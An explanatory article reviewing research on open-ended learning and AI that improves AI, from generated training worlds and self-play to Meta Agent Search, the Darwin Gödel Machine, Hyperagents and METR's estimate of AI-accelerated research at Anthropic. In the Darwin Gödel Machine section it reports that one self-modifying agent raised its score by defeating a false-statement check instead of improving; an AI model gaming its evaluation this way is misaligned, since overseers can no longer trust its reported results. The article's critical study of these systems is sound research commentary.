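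This definition clarifies the problem for a model of interestingness. Nobody can calculate the sum until the family of tasks is known, and the tasks that would justify a new concept may not exist yet. Cao and Yang call this the verifier gap. A fixed judge may therefore reject an idea whose value becomes clear only later. Cao and Yang suggest keeping some apparently useless ideas for longer, as happens in human science when many researchers follow their own curiosity.

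Momennejad and Raileanu propose calling something interesting if it increases the range of solutions an agent can build by combining what it knows. This definition does not depend on human taste, but they offer it as a theoretical framework, and a working system would still need a way to measure that range.

The objection seems weak for now, because the agents in the OMNI experiments were far from running out of things that people find interesting. It is stronger against the hope that the same method will take AI well beyond humans. Zhang and colleagues had a more immediate worry. They expected that a task generator trained to score highly on a model of interestingness would eventually find tasks that did so without being interesting. They proposed to keep correcting the model with new human judgements, which would keep people involved.

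### Training in generated worlds

Clune proposed in 2019 that a neural network could generate the training environment, and Google DeepMind has since built networks that do this. Its Genie 3 model turns a text description into a photorealistic scene that a player can explore with a keyboard and mouse. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025), which included Clune, used Genie 3 to train an agent built on the company's Gemini model. A Gemini model scored a video of each attempt at a task from 0 to 100, and the agent then trained on the scored attempts.

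The researchers trained the agent on tasks in urban scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and tested it in natural scenes. It improved on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks. This is some evidence of generalisation, though most tasks involved finding the way to something. The researchers had also divided the worlds and tasks beforehand, so the experiment tested training in generated worlds rather than whether a system can keep inventing useful ones.

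The SIMA Team came closer to that in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had not trained on before. Another Gemini model set tasks that focused on the agent's weaker skills, such as using the crafting menu. The researchers had told this model to choose tasks that would help the agent progress in the game. After this training, the agent got much further than before and built a shelter within an hour. This progress is more convincing than the agent's scores from Gemini, which had also guided the training.

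The agent still relied heavily on people. Recordings of human players made up most of the data for its initial training, and the Gemini model it started from succeeded at only 3.2% of the game tasks before that training. Learning to play games also lowered the model's scores by about 15% on a mathematics test and 20% on a science test.

Google DeepMind announced the next version, Genie 4, in October 2026. It adds sound, advanced physics and more natural human movement, according to *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026). *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Google acknowledges objects and visual details can drift over time. This could be a problem for training on long tasks, because an agent cannot learn to remember where it left a tool if the tool may change while the agent is away.

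### Language models that set their own problems

Researchers have applied the same idea to language models. In systems such as Absolute Zero and R-Zero, a model invents problems, tries to solve them and learns from an automatic check of the answers. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) notes that most of this work stays in areas such as code and mathematics, where a program can check answers reliably.

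In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) went further and had one language model both write whole environments as code and learn to act in them. They report that major AI laboratories have considered spending more than $1 billion a year on training environments. Most such environments do not adapt as the agent improves, so the agent eventually has nothing more to learn from them.

SPADE does not ask a model which tasks are interesting. Instead, the designer writes a hint for each environment, and the agent tries the environment both with the hint and without it. The designer's reward is the difference:

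reward = score with hint − score without hint

Help makes almost no difference on tasks that are too easy, where the agent succeeds anyway, or impossible, where it fails anyway. The designer therefore earns the most reward from tasks that the agent can do with a little help but not yet alone. The designer and the agent share the same weights, so the model learns to design environments as well as to solve them. In OMNI-EPIC, by contrast, the foundation models that wrote and judged the tasks did not learn.

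Liu and colleagues tested the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, code and reasoning that it had not been trained on. After training on games it had written, it scored an average of 5.3 points higher than the best model trained on a fixed set of environments. In a separate experiment on using software tools, it gained 5.7 points on one benchmark and 13.9 on another.

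This is the best evidence so far that generated tasks can make an agent more general, because other people wrote the benchmarks, which covered different subjects from the training games. Two months earlier, Momennejad and Raileanu had observed that open-ended systems typically learn to handle variation within one environment or one family of games. SPADE went modestly beyond that. The published examples of its environments become more complex up to training step 384, but a run of that length is too short to show whether the improvement would continue indefinitely.

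SPADE does without a human-trained judge of what is interesting, but it still gets new ideas from human writing. Liu and colleagues found that it was critical to give the designer documents from a large collection of text and a memory of its earlier environments. They argue that without outside material, a model cannot set itself problems beyond what it already knows and tends to amplify its own errors.

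In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik and Dolev (2026) try to do without any human data. Two networks start with random weights. One writes programs for a simple universal computer, and the other learns to predict the programs' output. The first earns reward for output that is at the limit of what the second can predict. This is much closer to Clune's original idea of an algorithm that starts simple. Cowsik and Dolev call it an initial proof of concept. They test whether more of this training improves the second network's predictions of natural data, which neither network has seen.

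Prediction tasks always have a right answer to check against, but many things people would want a general AI to do, such as choosing a good research question, do not. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, an overview from November 2026, still lists self-play on open-world tasks and on tasks with no reliable check among its "blue-sky directions".

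## Can AI design better AI?

Most experiments in which AI designs AI change the program around the neural network, not the network itself. This program, called an agentic system, controls how a foundation model is used, including what to prompt it with, how many times to prompt it, which tools to provide and what to do with the answers. A simple agentic system prompts a model for an answer, then prompts the same model to criticise that answer, and then prompts it for a better one.

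In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), Hu, Lu and Clune proposed that AI should design these programs, and repeated Clune's argument that learned parts tend to replace hand-made ones. Most earlier attempts to automate this had changed only the wording of the prompts. Hu and colleagues had the AI write whole systems as code, which can in principle express any design.

### Meta Agent Search

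Their algorithm, Meta Agent Search, uses a foundation model as a "meta agent" that writes other agents:

1. The archive starts with several well-known designs made by people.
2. The meta agent reads the archive, describes a new design in words and writes it as a Python function. A framework of under 100 lines supplies the basics, such as a way to call the model.
3. The meta agent reviews its design twice to make sure that it is new.
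4. The program tests the new agent on a set of practice questions. If the code fails, the meta agent gets up to five attempts to repair it.
5. The agent goes into the archive with its score, and the cycle repeats.

Hu and colleagues ran a separate search of 30 rounds for each of four subjects. GPT-4 wrote the agents, and the weaker GPT-3.5 ran them to save money. The scores on questions kept out of the search were:

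| Test | Best hand-designed agent | Best discovered agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 65.8 | 79.4 |
| Mathematics | 39.0 | 53.4 |
| Mixed subjects | 65.9 | 69.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 31.6 | 34.6 |

The last two gains are about as large as the margins of error. Hu and colleagues suggested that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer many of those questions, and that a better program around it could not supply that knowledge.

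Some of the designs also worked on tasks or models other than those they were developed on. The top mathematics agent scored 69.5% on GSM8K, a different set of mathematics problems, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-designed agent. The top three mathematics agents also beat every hand-designed agent at reading comprehension, although two of them did slightly worse than the best hand-designed agent on the mixed-subject test. On small visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, one design found with GPT-3.5 scored 48.3% when run on the stronger Claude Sonnet, compared with 39.3% for the best hand-designed agent.

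Hu and colleagues place this work in Clune's first two pillars, learning the architecture and learning the learning algorithm. They count the agentic system as an architecture, and an agent that infers a rule from examples in its prompt as a learner. This stretches both terms, because the model's layers, weights and training did not change. Some of the gains may also come from compensating for a weak model. The best ARC design for GPT-3.5 had an elaborate way of criticising draft answers, but stronger models did better with a simpler one.

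That elaborate design combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12, none of which had scored especially well when they first appeared. Clune expects an archive to work this way, with ideas that seem mediocre at first becoming useful later. But this is one case, and it does not show that the archive helped overall.

### Whether the archive helps

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested this on the same four benchmarks by changing which designs the meta agent could see. In one version it saw every earlier design, as in Meta Agent Search. In another it saw only the seven human designs it started with and none of its own. In an "evolutionary" version it saw the seven best designs so far.

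The chosen agents averaged 52.2 on new questions when the meta agent saw every earlier design, 55.9 when it ignored its earlier inventions and 55.2 in the evolutionary version. The best of the original human designs averaged 49.0. Most of the difference between the first two methods came from mathematics, where they scored 41.2 and 51.8. El and colleagues ran each version only three times, so the small gap between the two better methods means little. The evolutionary version came out slightly ahead on the questions used during the search.

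So much of Meta Agent Search's success may come from making many attempts and keeping the best one, which doesn't require building on earlier ideas. The designs also tended to succeed on the same questions, so there was less to gain from keeping several and choosing between them. The designs were more alike when the search selected the best seven than when it ignored earlier inventions. This is awkward for an open-ended algorithm, which is supposed to produce many different kinds of solution.

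The search was often a poor investment, too. If C₀ is the cost of designing an agent and C₁ the cost of using it on one question, the total cost for n questions is:

C₀ + n × C₁

The discovered agents cost money to design and cost more per question than the human designs, so they had to get enough extra answers right to make up for both. On the reading comprehension and mixed-subject datasets, their cost per correct answer fell below that of the human designs after about 15,000 questions. On the other two datasets it never did, because the extra cost per question outweighed the gain in accuracy. Cheaper models would lower the design cost, but to break even on those two datasets the agents would also have to become cheaper to run or more accurate.

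### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In Meta Agent Search, the meta agent itself never improves. Zhang, Hu and colleagues, again including Clune, tried to remove this limit in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) with a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that changes itself only when it can prove the change is beneficial. Such proofs are not feasible in practice, so the new system makes a change and then tests it.

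A run starts with one simple agent that can execute commands and edit files. In each round, the program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent examines logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The copy joins the archive if it can still edit software, even if it scores lower than its parent.

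After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems in Python software, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and learned to try a task several times and pick the best attempt. Their SWE-bench score was about the same as that of the best open-source agent designed by people, but below those of the best commercial agents.

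The search selected the winning agent partly by its score on the same SWE-bench tasks, so 50.0% may slightly overstate its ability. On Polyglot, the winner scored 38.0% on the tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Still, other tests suggest that most of the improvement was real. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot without further changes. When the researchers replaced its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the original agent using the newer model.

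Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon levelled off. When each new version replaced the last, one bad change made later improvements harder. The full system did better than both, and two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents. These results don't contradict El and colleagues, because the Darwin Gödel Machine uses its archive to choose a parent and doesn't show the model every earlier design at once.

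These experiments count as self-improvement only if a higher coding score means the agent is better at improving itself. That is plausible when the agent is itself software, but a score can also rise without any gain in skill. In a side experiment on reducing false statements, one agent raised its score by defeating the check instead of making fewer false statements.

People had also fixed the foundation model, the benchmark, the rule for choosing parents and the procedure that turned failures into instructions for the next change. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

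### Hyperagents

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that last procedure editable. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part does the task and another can modify the whole program, including itself. This matters most outside coding, where an agent that gets better at its task, such as writing poetry, does not thereby get better at editing its own code.

The researchers had the system work on two such tasks in the same run. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to walk, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. The median test scores over five runs were:

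| Version | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Modifying part fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The rise from zero in paper review is less impressive than it looks, because the starting agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format. A coin toss would get about half the decisions right, and an existing reviewer designed by people scored 0.630. The hyperagents' advantage over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant, but they needed no hand adaptation. On Polyglot, they improved about as much as the original system, which people had built specifically for coding.

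Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the system had become better at improving agents. They took the modifying parts from these runs, stopped them from changing, and gave each 50 rounds to build an agent that could grade answers to mathematics Olympiad problems. The original modifying part and those from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine made practically no progress. Those from the hyperagents produced much better graders. These modifying parts had acquired general methods, such as keeping notes between rounds and tracking how each version performed.

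This is the most direct evidence here that an AI system can improve its own method of improvement. The effect may be narrower than it seems, because the starting grader also scored zero for using the wrong format, and the transferred hyperagents came from runs that had already overcome that problem. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement. In the main experiments, people still supplied the model, the tasks, the scoring and the rule for choosing parents.

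Another group has since let part of the scoring change during the search. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) evolved a code reviewer alongside the coding agent and used the reviewer's verdicts to guide the search. A new reviewer replaces the old one only if it better matches a fixed set of known verdicts, which keeps the reviewer and agent from drifting away from sound judgments together. On unseen tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the resulting agent scored 82.1%, against 75.0% for a search with fixed evaluators.

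Both agents used GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting. In a standard hand-written program, the same model scored 68.8% at that setting and 83.0% at the high one. Automated redesign therefore raised the score about as much as letting the model reason for longer. Combining the two raised it to 85.7%, only 2.7 points more than the standard program at the high setting.

### Recursive's automated research

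Recursive, the company Clune co-founded, has applied similar methods to the design and training of neural networks. This is closer to his original first two pillars. Its system proposes an idea, writes the code, runs an experiment and uses the result to choose the next one, with many lines of research running at once. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) gives results on three benchmarks:

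| Task | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small language model for five minutes (prediction error, lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| Train a small language model to a set standard (seconds) | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| Speed up 235 small programs for AI chips (1.0 is the estimated limit) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

In the five-minute task, the system beat the best result from a community of several dozen people and hundreds of their AI agents. It combined changes to the architecture, the memory for recent words, the optimiser and several other parts. Even from a much cruder starting point, it reached 0.9344, slightly better than the community's result. Recursive acknowledges that this does not prove the system rediscovered the techniques independently, since its underlying models may have learned them from public sources.

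The improvement on the second task was under 3%, though people had already worked hard to bring the time down. Recursive chose all three benchmarks partly because they give quick, clear scores. It also checked for reward hacks, ways of raising a score without doing the job. Such clear feedback is much less common in real research. The AI company Prime Intellect ran 153 autonomous attempts at a similar speed contest with 18 models. It wrote in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* that it was not strongly convinced that methods found this way would carry over to real training. Socher (2026), in a talk also called *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, likewise distinguished self-improving research systems from short optimisation runs of this kind.

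In October 2026 the company released a more practical test, a coding model called Flint that runs on a laptop. According to Recursive's *Introducing Flint*, a few employees working with AI agents built it from scratch in less than four months. The model has 40 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, but uses only 2.5 billion of them to process each word or part of a word. The company reports that Flint scores higher on coding benchmarks than any other model of this type with fewer than 50 billion parameters.

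The research system, which Recursive calls the Eureka Machine, contributed to nearly every part of the work. It tried different sizes and arrangements of the network's components and picked the design with the best predicted combination of speed and coding ability. After the model was trained, the system found a way to compress it in nearly half as many training steps as the team's standard method. It also wrote fast code for particular laptop chips.

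People set the goal, a fast coding model for local use, and chose the benchmarks it should do well on. The architecture search started from an existing type of design with 35 billion parameters and adjusted it. Flint is good evidence that automated research can help produce a competitive small model, but no similar team worked without the Eureka Machine for comparison, so nobody can say how much time the system saved.

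It also isn't yet recursive self-improvement, which would require Flint or a successor to make the Eureka Machine better at building the next model. Recursive describes this as its goal and Flint as the starting point. Flint itself seems unlikely to lead the research, because the company advises users to break complex tasks into smaller ones, as Flint may need more guidance than the larger commercial models.

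### Faster research at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how much AI helps to build the strongest models comes from METR, which evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

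METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up.

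It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, then without AI's help Anthropic would be going about 1.2 times as fast as before. But the 80% is a judgement that outsiders can't easily check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

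Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. The company said in a stock-market filing that it might soon meet this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has, as she writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

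Doubling the pace once gives two years of progress in one, but the acceleration compounds only if each better model raises the pace again. About a year of data from one company can't establish that. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but its evidence came mostly from tasks with clear answers. Progress may be slower on work where people disagree about what counts as a good result.

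A laboratory can also double its pace while people still choose the goals and approve the changes. METR's estimate measures how quickly Anthropic's models improve. AI that helps build its successors can raise that figure, but the estimate doesn't show that the research could run without human steering.
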